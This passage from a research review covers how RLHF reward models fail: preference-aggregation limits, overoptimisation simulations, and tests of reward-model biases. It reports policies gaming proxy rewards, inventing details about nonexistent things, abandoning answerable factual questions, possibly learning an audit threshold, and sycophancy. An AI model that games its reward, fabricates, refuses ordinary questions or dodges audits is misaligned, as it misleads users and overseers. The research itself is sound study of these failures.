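If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can avoid losing about half of the possible average satisfaction in some cases. Suppose 9.4% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all others, while the remaining 90.6% get 0 from the special answer and 0.05 from each of the others. At β = 4, the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every answer wins half its comparisons against every other. The special answer gives an average satisfaction of 0.094 and the others 0.045, but it can't be identified from the data. With many answers to choose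 from, a method will almost certainly pick one of the others.

RLHF can do far worse when a KL constraint keeps the policy near its starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their construction has three answers:

- a common answer, which features in almost every comparison but which the policy hardly ever writes. A large majority gets 1 from it;
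- a decent answer, from which the majority gets 1/β;
- a niche answer, from which the majority gets nothing but a tiny minority gets 1. The minority gets nothing from the other two.

The decent answer and the niche answer both lose nearly all their comparisons with the common one. The minority's votes can make the niche answer win slightly more often than the decent one, so the reward model scores it higher. The starting model splits its output between these two answers. The KL limit of 0.69 nats lets the policy put nearly all its output on either one but not switch to the common answer, so it produces the niche answer nearly every time. At β = 10, a minority of one user in 6,000 is enough to cause this, and average satisfaction is about 600 times lower than with the decent answer. Without the KL constraint, the loss in average satisfaction could never exceed a factor of 25.

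In this example, the usual safeguard against overoptimisation makes the outcome worse, because it removes the one answer that the reward model scored sensibly. But the example works only if labelers spend nearly all their time on an answer that the policy won't write. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can fail this badly when the comparisons come from the starting model's own answers. They also prove that distortion can be unlimited, whatever β is, if developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly rather than independently.

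Nash learning from human feedback avoids these failures by not using a score. It treats training as a game between two policies, each optimized to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. At the game's Nash equilibrium, people prefer the policy's answers at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy within the same KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the unsquared factor, 2.07 at β = 4, with or without a KL constraint and for any choice of pairs. No method can guarantee lower distortion when each user gives one comparison.

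Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, favour Nash learning for a different reason. They show that it approximates a voting rule called the maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other head to head, this rule picks it. If no such answer exists, the policy varies its output instead of settling on an arbitrary winner. In the example of the 51% and the 49%, though, the policy writes A every time, and nearly half of users get their last choice. The reasons for choosing B as a compromise are therefore also reasons against Nash learning. A guarantee about the worst population does not rule out a poor result in a particular one.

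### What single labels cannot reveal

A developer who knew why labelers disagreed could choose a response that fits the cause. If individual labelers are inconsistent, averaging their labels is reasonable. If groups of labelers have different needs, the developer might offer each group different answers.

Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A and 40% favour answer B. This could happen because every labeler picks A with a probability of 60%, or because 60% of labelers always pick A and the other 40% always pick B. In both cases, two labelers agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and training on the labels would produce the same reward model. The only way to tell the cases apart is to ask the same labeler twice. The two answers match 52% of the time in the first case and always match in the second.

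Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a formula. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and take each labeler's average over many repeats. Then

disagreement between labelers − disagreement of labelers with themselves = ½ × variance of those averages

The left-hand side is 48% minus 0% if labelers are in firm camps, and 48% minus 48%, or zero, if they all waver equally. Repeat judgements therefore help distinguish these cases in a dataset. The formula assumes that a labeler's second choice is independent of the first, so people who remember their first choice and repeat it will look firmer than they are.

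Indifference can also produce a 60:40 split. If 20% of labelers prefer A and the other 80% see no difference and pick at random, A gets 60% of the labels. Asked twice, these labelers would give matching answers 60% of the time, but a mixture of firm and wavering labelers could match that often too. Developers can detect indifference only if labelers can record a tie. Saravanan and colleagues prove that separating the three explanations requires both repeats and ties. On simulated labels, their method worked with 512 single labels per question and at most 64 of each richer kind of label. With the usual single label per pair, a developer can't make an estimate for each question but could estimate averages over many questions.

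Repeat judgements show how much of the disagreement is lasting, but not what the camps are. Suppose that in one population all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally common, while in another, half the labelers rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A. In both populations, every comparison splits 50:50 and each labeler gives the same answer when asked again. But B is a compromise between two opposed camps only in the second population. Having labelers rank all three answers would make the difference obvious.

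*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, states that identifying hidden types of labeler requires rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, but the Bradley–Terry loss treats the pairs within a ranking as separate votes. In 2022, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* reported that the basic question of whether the types can be identified was not fully understood for mixtures of Bradley–Terry labelers, even when every win rate is known exactly.

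A developer who only wants the answer with the highest average satisfaction doesn't need to find the camps. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person must compare the same pair. If a person prefers x to y with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the gap in that person's satisfaction satisfies

β × gap = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

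A single comparison gives an unbiased estimate of only the first term. At β = 4, a true gap of 1 is then estimated as 0.24 on average, and a true gap of 0.05 as 0.025. The strong preference shrinks proportionally more than the weak one, which is why the 9.4% minority was undervalued. Each further comparison by the same person adds a term to the estimate, and ten comparisons recover 0.68 of the gap of 1.

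The number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of the precision required, so detecting a difference in average satisfaction half as large takes only a fixed number of extra repeats per person. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate, although one of their algorithms uses only a constant number of comparisons per person on average. Existing data are poorly suited to any of these methods. In Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and not necessarily on the same pair.

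### Preferences that go round in a circle

Pooled preferences may not form a ranking. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob ranks green over red over blue, and Carla ranks blue over green over red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

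No set of scores can reproduce these votes. For a Bradley–Terry model to predict that red beats blue two-thirds of the time, red's score must be higher than blue's by log 2, or about 0.69. Blue's score must be higher than green's by the same amount, and green's higher than red's. Added together, these gaps would put red's score 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three colours the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

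*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that preferences can lack a matching set of scores even when they don't form a cycle. In the example of the 51% and 49%, majorities rank A over B over C, with no cycle. But B always beats C, and A beats B slightly more than half the time, so any scores that fit these two rates would predict that A beats C nearly always. A actually beats C 51% of the time.

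Pukdee and colleagues show that a developer can guarantee a perfect fit by drawing the preferred answer from one source and the rejected answer from another, independently of each other. For instance, a strong model could write all the preferred answers and a weak model all the rejected ones. But the labels then record the developer's ranking of the two models, and the data no longer include the human preferences that are hard to fit.

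### Changing the loss or the network

One reply to the Borda theorem is to change the weights in the training loss. In the first example, counting each comparison of A with B 25 times would put A first. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) worked out a systematic version. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that a suitably reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can guarantee that the scores respect pairwise majorities and any unanimous preference. This guarantee does not show whether the majority's favourite is a better choice than the compromise. It also does not help when the majority preferences form a circle, because any order of scores then contradicts some majority.

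Another reply is that real data may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majorities when a single person labels each pair. Each observed win rate is then either 0 or 1, so an answer that wins all its comparisons also has the highest Borda count. But one person's label may differ from the population's majority preference. If a different person from the 51:49 population labels each of the three pairs, A wins both its comparisons only 26% of the time, while B wins both of its own 49% of the time.

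Dong and colleagues ask whether a better network would help. A reward model computes the score from its internal representation of an answer, so answers with the same representation get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss, which is the loss beyond what would remain with perfect knowledge of the labelers' win rates, into two parts. One part comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the representation becomes more detailed. The other part comes from win rates that no set of scores can fit. A lower bound on this part rises as the representation becomes more detailed, because the added detail exposes more circles.

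In their smallest example, three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. A coarse representation does not distinguish the first answer from the third, while a finer one separates all three. With either representation, the reward model does best by giving every answer the same score, which leaves an excess loss of 0.057 nats per comparison of two different answers. The finer representation only moves that loss from the first part to the second.

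Dong and colleagues conclude from synthetic data and real preferences about jokes and sushi that the best level of detail depends on the dataset and is often intermediate. The evidence for a trade-off in total loss is weaker than it looks, because a more detailed representation that keeps all the old distinctions also allows all the old scores, so the best achievable fit can't get worse. Any increase in total loss must therefore come from how the scores were fitted or from the limits that the theorem places on them. The firmer result is that circles in the labelers' combined preferences set a minimum loss that no improvement to the network can remove, even if every labeler is careful and consistent.

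## Simulations with a known true reward

The theory does not predict how large a reward model's errors are or how soon a policy finds them. Measuring these requires observing true quality throughout training. Asking people to compare answers at every stage would take a very large number of labels, because the differences are often small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a second reward model in place of people.

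Many later studies have copied their design. A large reward model, the gold model, scores pairs of answers from the starting model. Researchers label the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen and train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels. They then optimise a policy against the proxy and track how the gold model scores the policy's answers. The simulation treats the gold model's scores as true quality, and the policy never receives them.

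The labels are therefore correct by definition, unless the researchers add mistakes on purpose. If gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, the cause is the reward model and the optimisation, because there are no human labelers.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the gold model. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 comparisons. Gold reward first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward was close to

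- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between proxies and between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast gold reward rises at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. In the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. If the peak came at 32 draws (2.5 nats), the whole gain would be lost by about 60,000 draws (10 nats). In the formula for reinforcement learning, gold reward returns to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

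Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted the data best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of training. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies led to higher gold reward, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller β, which lets the policy move further before gold reward peaks. More comparisons also raised gold reward, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to gold reward, but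 using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues had not expected to find that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy any faster. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Best-of-n picks from answers sampled from the starting model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence affects neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. KL divergence is therefore a good measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing the two.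 The methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

At any given divergence, runs with a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, had higher proxy reward than runs without one, but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

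They also used the fall in gold reward to rule out the simplest explanation for it. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then

expected gain in gold reward = gain in proxy reward × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of every gain in proxy reward is a real improvement and the other half is error. Under this model, gold reward never falls, however hard one optimises the proxy. Since it did fall in the simulations, the proxy's errors must have had heavier tails than the model assumes or depended on the kind of answer, as in the counterexamples of Kwa and colleagues.

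Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods. The study had no proxy or gold model, so it measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to a human answer from the dataset. The formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the decline in win rates, and may have made it worse.

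### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the two constants depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in 2026 with much larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and all 300,000 of these pairs, and larger training sets covered more prompts. They ran best-of-n on 128 other prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

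With M comparisons, this peak closely followed

a + b × √(log M)

which is the form that their theorem had suggested. With the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between peaks, compared with 80.3% for a formula using √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. For the larger proxies the figure was between 97% and 99%. In another set of runs, the gold model's labels became random draws from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed a third of them. The figure then fell to about 95% or 96%. Reweighting the answers in place of best-of-n gave much the same results.

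The experiments can't establish the exact form of the curve. Log M fit about as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy, accounting for 99.0% of the variation, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, when scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ in between by more than about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests, however, favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

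Whichever form is correct, further improvement soon requires far more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would improve the result by the same amount again if the true form is log M, and by about three-quarters as much if it is √(log M).

The fit is more impressive because the theorem assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, and these were not. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail on the bad side than on the good side. But the experiments only involved selecting or reweighting answers that the starting model had already written. Nobody has yet tested the formula on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or with human labels.

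### What the unearned reward consists of

A curve of gold reward shows when optimisation stops helping but not what the policy has learned to do. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, investigated this in the most detailed simulation so far. They put proxy and gold reward on the same scale and calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

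A share of 0 means the whole gain was real, 1 means none of it was, and anything above 1 means quality fell. Economists use "rent" to mean income that a firm gets by influencing its regulator without producing anything of value, and Wang and colleagues treat unbacked reward as the equivalent of rent.

Wang and colleagues fixed their main hypotheses and measures before running the experiments. They trained policies from two families of open models, Qwen and Llama, against a proxy from each family. All the policies and proxies had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models. The Qwen proxy learned faster than the Llama proxy, so they trained it on 3,000 comparisons and the Llama proxy on 20,000. Each proxy then predicted the gold reward's choice on 79.8% of new pairs. Policy training lasted 600 steps with a KL penalty.

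By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off, and it never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak for any combination of policy and proxy. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the unmatched share of the proxy gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

Wang and colleagues then tested the policies on 300 factual questions and, separately, on questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented studies, laws and novels. For the invented things, the honest response was to say that they couldn't be verified. An AI judge classified the replies.

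| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy still answered nearly everything and made up details more often than before, though the rate was already so high that it could not rise much. Policies trained against the Llama proxy changed far more. They mostly stopped answering factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Both proxies had the same accuracy, so a developer could not have predicted either outcome from that figure.

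The proxies' scores largely account for the difference. On answers from the untrained policies, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above admissions of uncertainty. On the Qwen policy's answers, the Llama proxy scored the two about the same before training and scored inventions lower after it. However, the Llama proxy also scored inventions higher on the untrained Llama policy's answers, by 0.56 standard deviations, yet training against this proxy cut inventions from 95% to 30%.

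To measure how much of the unbacked reward came from style, Wang and colleagues removed one stylistic habit at a time from the answers and scored them again. Formatting such as bullet points and headings accounted for 35% of it when both policy and proxy were Qwen models, but at most 4% under the Llama proxy, where lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%. All eight habits together explained between 6% and 30%. Greater length was associated with another 14% to 30%, which overlaps with the share from formatting; in the most extreme case, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At least half of the unbacked reward therefore came from something other than length and these habits.

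Proxies scored answers from policies in their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high, but this bias was there from the start and did not grow with optimisation. The amount of training data had a far larger effect on exploitation. With best-of-n at 64 draws, the average unbacked share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

Wang and colleagues also looked for these habits in three series of public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The use of formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively, in the stage that uses preference data, then stayed flat in the last stage, where the reward comes from automatic checks. Training on preferences therefore encourages this habit outside the simulation too. The extra formatting may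 still be worthwhile, because nobody knows the true reward for these models and many readers may like bullet points.

### Why some runs collapse and others level off

Gold reward fell in the runs of 2022 and merely stopped rising in those of Wang and colleagues. A calculation by Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, helps to explain how both can happen. In a small training step, reinforcement learning makes each answer more or less likely roughly in proportion to how far its proxy score lies above or below the average for that prompt. The change in average gold reward is then proportional to

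average of (proxy score − average proxy score) × (gold score − average gold score)

where all the averages cover the answers that the policy currently writes. This quantity is the covariance of the two scores. Gold reward rises while the covariance is positive, levels off when it reaches zero, and falls when it turns negative.

In Gans's example of three answers, the covariance is positive at first because the policy mostly chooses between a good answer and a mediocre one. Once the policy no longer chooses the mediocre answer, only the best and the worst remain. The worst scores slightly higher, so the covariance is negative and quality collapses. If the worst answer had been as good as the best, the covariance would have been zero, and quality would have levelled off while the score rose slowly. Whether quality levels off or collapses therefore depends on whether the remaining differences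 that the proxy rewards are harmful.

Something like this may explain the differences between Wang and colleagues' runs. Gold reward rose slightly with length for Qwen policies and fell for Llama policies, which also had a higher unbacked share. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the Qwen policies used the extra length to elaborate and the Llama policies used it for padding.

They attribute the levelling-off to the KL penalty. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues trained without one in most of their runs, but the evidence is thin. A single exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations of gold reward, which is within the range of the standard runs. Even with the penalty, the policies ended between 112 and 261 nats from where they started, much further than best-of-n could go with any feasible number of draws. If a penalty only makes training settle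 earlier, as Gao and colleagues found in 2022, some of the flat curves might have turned down with more training.

The quality of the proxy also matters. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small policy without any penalty against three proxies, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs. Overoptimisation was most visible with the least accurate proxy. With the 85.7% proxy, the curves peaked and declined under some training methods and flattened under others. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the proxies of Wang, Du and colleagues were less accurate than the 85.7% proxy and gold reward still held up.

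Average reward can also stay flat while a policy gets much worse on particular kinds of prompt. The Llama policy trained against the Llama proxy went from answering 35% of factual questions correctly to 2%, yet its average gold reward did not fall noticeably. The prompts used for that average rarely included questions without an answer or with a false premise, so the average missed behaviour that showed up in the tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this as the usual pattern in language models, which seldom fail at a task completely but learn to look good under evaluation.

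### Combining several proxies

If two reward models make different mistakes, they probably won't overrate the same answers. A developer can therefore train several reward models and score each answer by their average, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles help against overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. As Wang, Du and colleagues summarise the latter result, reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same errors, and combining them can't correct an error they all make.

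Two tests from 2026 are less encouraging. Wang, Liu and Blanchet combined five proxies into an ensemble, which reached a peak gold reward of 0.94 with the average score and 1.00 with the penalty for disagreement. Ordinary reinforcement learning against a single proxy peaked at 1.20. However, the ensemble's members used different, small networks from the one behind the single proxy, so the ensemble may have done worse because its members were worse reward models.

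Wang, Du and colleagues gave the policy the lower of the Qwen proxy's score and the Llama proxy's. The proxies came from different model families, so a shared family was not the problem. The ensemble worked when measured by gold reward, which ended slightly higher than with the Qwen proxy alone, and the unbacked share fell from 41% to 22%. But two AI judges from another family preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's only 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% without the ensemble. Its answers also averaged 728 tokens, compared with 424 without the ensemble. The result comes from two runs that differed by several points, but it is still a warning that a fix can look successful or harmful depending on which evaluator is treated as correct.

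### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

A fixed proxy is trained only on the starting model's answers. New labels on the policy's current answers can correct the proxy's errors there. In 2025, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied repeated rounds of such labelling. According to Wang and colleagues, they found that overoptimisation shrinks with each round, but by less each time.

Ye and Benton tested whether each new label helps more when it comes with written feedback. A strong language model played the expert, writing a long assessment of each answer and then scoring it. In one task, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research. The proxy in each task was a copy of the model being trained. They compared every method with training directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by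 39 and 18 points out of 100, respectively, but needed far more assessments than a human expert could supply.

A proxy that never learned from the expert recovered only 8% of this improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. Adding the expert's feedback to the proxy's instructions, as a rubric or as worked examples, raised recovery to as much as 35% for stories but didn't help for plans. Training the proxy on the expert's full assessments, with fresh ones every few hundred steps, recovered about 80% of the improvement for stories with up to 20 times fewer assessments, and all of it with a third as many. For plans, it recovered all of the improvement with a tenth as many.

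The written reasoning was essential. When Ye and Benton gave the proxy only the expert's scores on the same number of stories, the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps in every round. Each refresh brought the proxy's scores back in line with the expert's on the policy's current answers, but the scores quickly diverged again. Refreshing also has to happen before the policy overoptimises, because they found overoptimisation difficult to reverse. They ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differ only in their random seed can vary a lot.

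### Occasional checks against the truth

It takes less work to check only a few of the policy's answers during training. Wang, Du and colleagues simulated this by auditing each answer with some probability. An audited answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set margin. They set the penalty in inverse proportion to the audit probability, so the expected penalty was the same however often they audited. They also tried auditing only answers that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. The policy and the main proxy were Qwen models throughout.

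| Training | Answers audited | Win rate over the starting model | Unbacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 41% |
| Fine of 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 20% |
| Fine of 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 21% |
| Fine of 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 11% |
| Fine of 20, where the proxies disagree | 8% | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | Below 0% |
| No audits, penalty for length | 0% | 60.4% | 60% |

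The win rates come from the two AI judges, because gold reward is not a neutral measure once it is used in training. Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones, with a gain of about 4 points for every tenfold increase in frequency. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to rare but enormous fines dominating the training steps in which they occur, so that a few answers that happen to be fined have a large effect on the policy. The fines seem to matter more than the extra information, since replacing the score of 5% of answers without any fine raised the win rate only to 68.0%.

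Auditing where the proxies disagree achieved the highest win rate of any partial scheme, closing about 70% of the gap between no audits and full gold reward. But it was no more efficient per audit than choosing answers at random, and the share of answers audited rose above the planned 5% as the policy changed. There was also a 3.7% excess of answers just below the level of disagreement that triggers an audit, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The policy may have learned where the threshold was, but the difference could also be due to chance.

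A length penalty, which many developers use, lowered the win rate below the rate with no audits. It shortened the answers to 152 tokens, but the unbacked share rose.

### Allowing for the proxy's errors in advance

A developer can also train the policy to allow for possible errors in the proxy's scores. Distributionally robust optimisation assumes that the true scores for a prompt lie within some total distance δ of the proxy's, and trains the policy to do as well as possible in the worst case. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that this makes the policy too cautious. They instead minimise regret, the gap in performance between the policy and the best policy, for the same set of possible true scores.

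Gans's three answers illustrate the difference. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, but the third answer has the lowest true quality. An ordinary policy with no KL penalty would always produce the third answer, for a true quality of 0.40. With δ = 0.2, the worst-case method divides its output equally between the first and third answers, for a quality of 0.65. The regret method produces the third answer 55% of the time and the first 45%, for a quality of 0.63. It follows the proxy's ranking more closely, which lowers quality slightly here because the ranking is wrong. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that the regret method does at least as well as the worst-case method when the ranking is right. Both methods become ordinary optimisation as δ approaches zero.

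In practice, their algorithm adds a bonus to answers that score well but that the policy rarely writes, and it increases δ as the policy moves away from the starting model. With the proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, their algorithm reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 and 1.27 for two standard forms of reinforcement learning and 0.79 for the worst-case method. With the proxy that agreed on 95.2% of pairs, all these methods performed similarly because the proxy had little error left to guard against.

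The comparison overstates how well every method would work in practice, because it reports the best point of each run, which a developer without a gold model couldn't identify. It may overstate the new method's performance more than the others', since Wang, Liu and Blanchet chose its settings with the help of the gold model's scores. Using a better proxy improves results without relying on those scores, but it requires better labels or more of them.

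### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model always gives the same verdict on the same two answers, and its judgements don't get worse as it labels more pairs. Adding random mistakes doesn't make it much more like a person. When Aouad and colleagues changed a third of the labels, each change depended only on how close the two scores were. People who are tired, or who all believe the same falsehood, make systematic mistakes that a reward model can learn. A single gold score also represents a single set of preferences, so the conflicts between labelers that produce the Borda count never arise. When Ye and Benton's simulated expert graded the same story again, its score changed by 4 or 5 points out of 100, but they concede that it is simpler than a real expert.

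A gold model also has flaws, which the simulation treats as correct. When Ye and Benton trained directly on their expert's scores for long enough, the policy's answers lost their variety, and the researchers had to decide by hand where to stop. If the proxy shares a flaw with the gold model, the flaw doesn't show up as an error, which makes overoptimisation look milder than it is. The small size of most proxies may make it look worse, because a company can afford a reward model much closer in size to the policy. The shape of the curves is therefore better evidence about real training than the distance at which they peak.

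Sycophancy is the clearest example of how much the results depend on the gold model. Wang, Du and colleagues found that policies often adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested, but no more often after training than before. Gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for such answers, so the labels did not train the proxies to favour agreement, and the proxies scored agreeing and disagreeing answers about the same. If the labels came from people who enjoy being agreed with, a proxy would learn to reward agreement, and Wang and colleagues expect that sycophancy would then grow with training.

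## Tests of what reward models reward

Simulations reveal a reward model's errors only when a policy exploits them, but researchers can also test the reward model directly, without training a policy. They change one feature of an answer, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. If a wrong answer scores higher when reworded to sound more certain, the reward model has made an error, and researchers can identify it without a gold model.

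*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on five open reward models. Three models from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI were close to the best available. The fifth dates from 2023 and uses an older network called DeBERTa. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems and exam questions, so that the researchers could hold correctness fixed.

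### Changing one feature at a time

For the length test, a language model solved each mathematics problem 100 times, and Fein and colleagues kept one correct and one wrong solution, both under 200 words on average. The language model then rewrote the correct solution to be longer, averaging 477 words. A reward model whose scores don't depend on length should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long.

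The hedging test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. A direct correct answer may deserve a higher score than a hedged one, but a hedged correct answer should still outscore a wrong one. The agreement test added a wrong suggestion to the user's question. It used only questions for which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one, normal length | Correct solution beats wrong one, long version | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | User's wrong answer scores higher |
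|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |

On solutions of normal length, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance, yet it scored the long correct solutions above the wrong ones 84% of the time, so it was rewarding length rather than mathematics. The newer models instead marked down the long solutions, most of all the Allen Institute's model. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and on this test they overcorrected. Some of the drop may be deserved if the rewriting that lengthened the solutions also introduced mistakes. On a broad set of prompts, though, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with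 rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47.

When correct answers were hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics, each of the five reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. When both answers were wrong, the four newer models scored the hedged version higher on fewer than 6% of the mathematics questions. A policy would therefore gain reward by stating guesses as facts, as some policies did in the simulation by Wang, Du and colleagues.

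The models differed most on the agreement test. When the user suggested the correct answer, the newer models gave it the higher score between 84% and nearly 100% of the time, so they distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. The DeBERTa model gave the suggested answer the higher score 60% of the time when it was correct and 63% of the time when it was wrong. It had ranked the answers to all these questions correctly before the user made a suggestion, so its results may reflect general instability as much as sycophancy.

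Fein and colleagues also varied the order of the options listed in a question. On multiple-choice mathematics, accuracy varied with the position of the correct option, with standard deviations between 8 and 28 points. The order should make no difference, because a reward model scores one answer at a time. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the newer ones tended to favour the first. On general exam questions, the effect nearly disappeared for two of the Skywork models.

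Finally, they tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers to real user prompts, they measured how probable the answer was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and compared this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but one reached 0.37, which would account for 14% of the variation in how a reward model ranked the answers.

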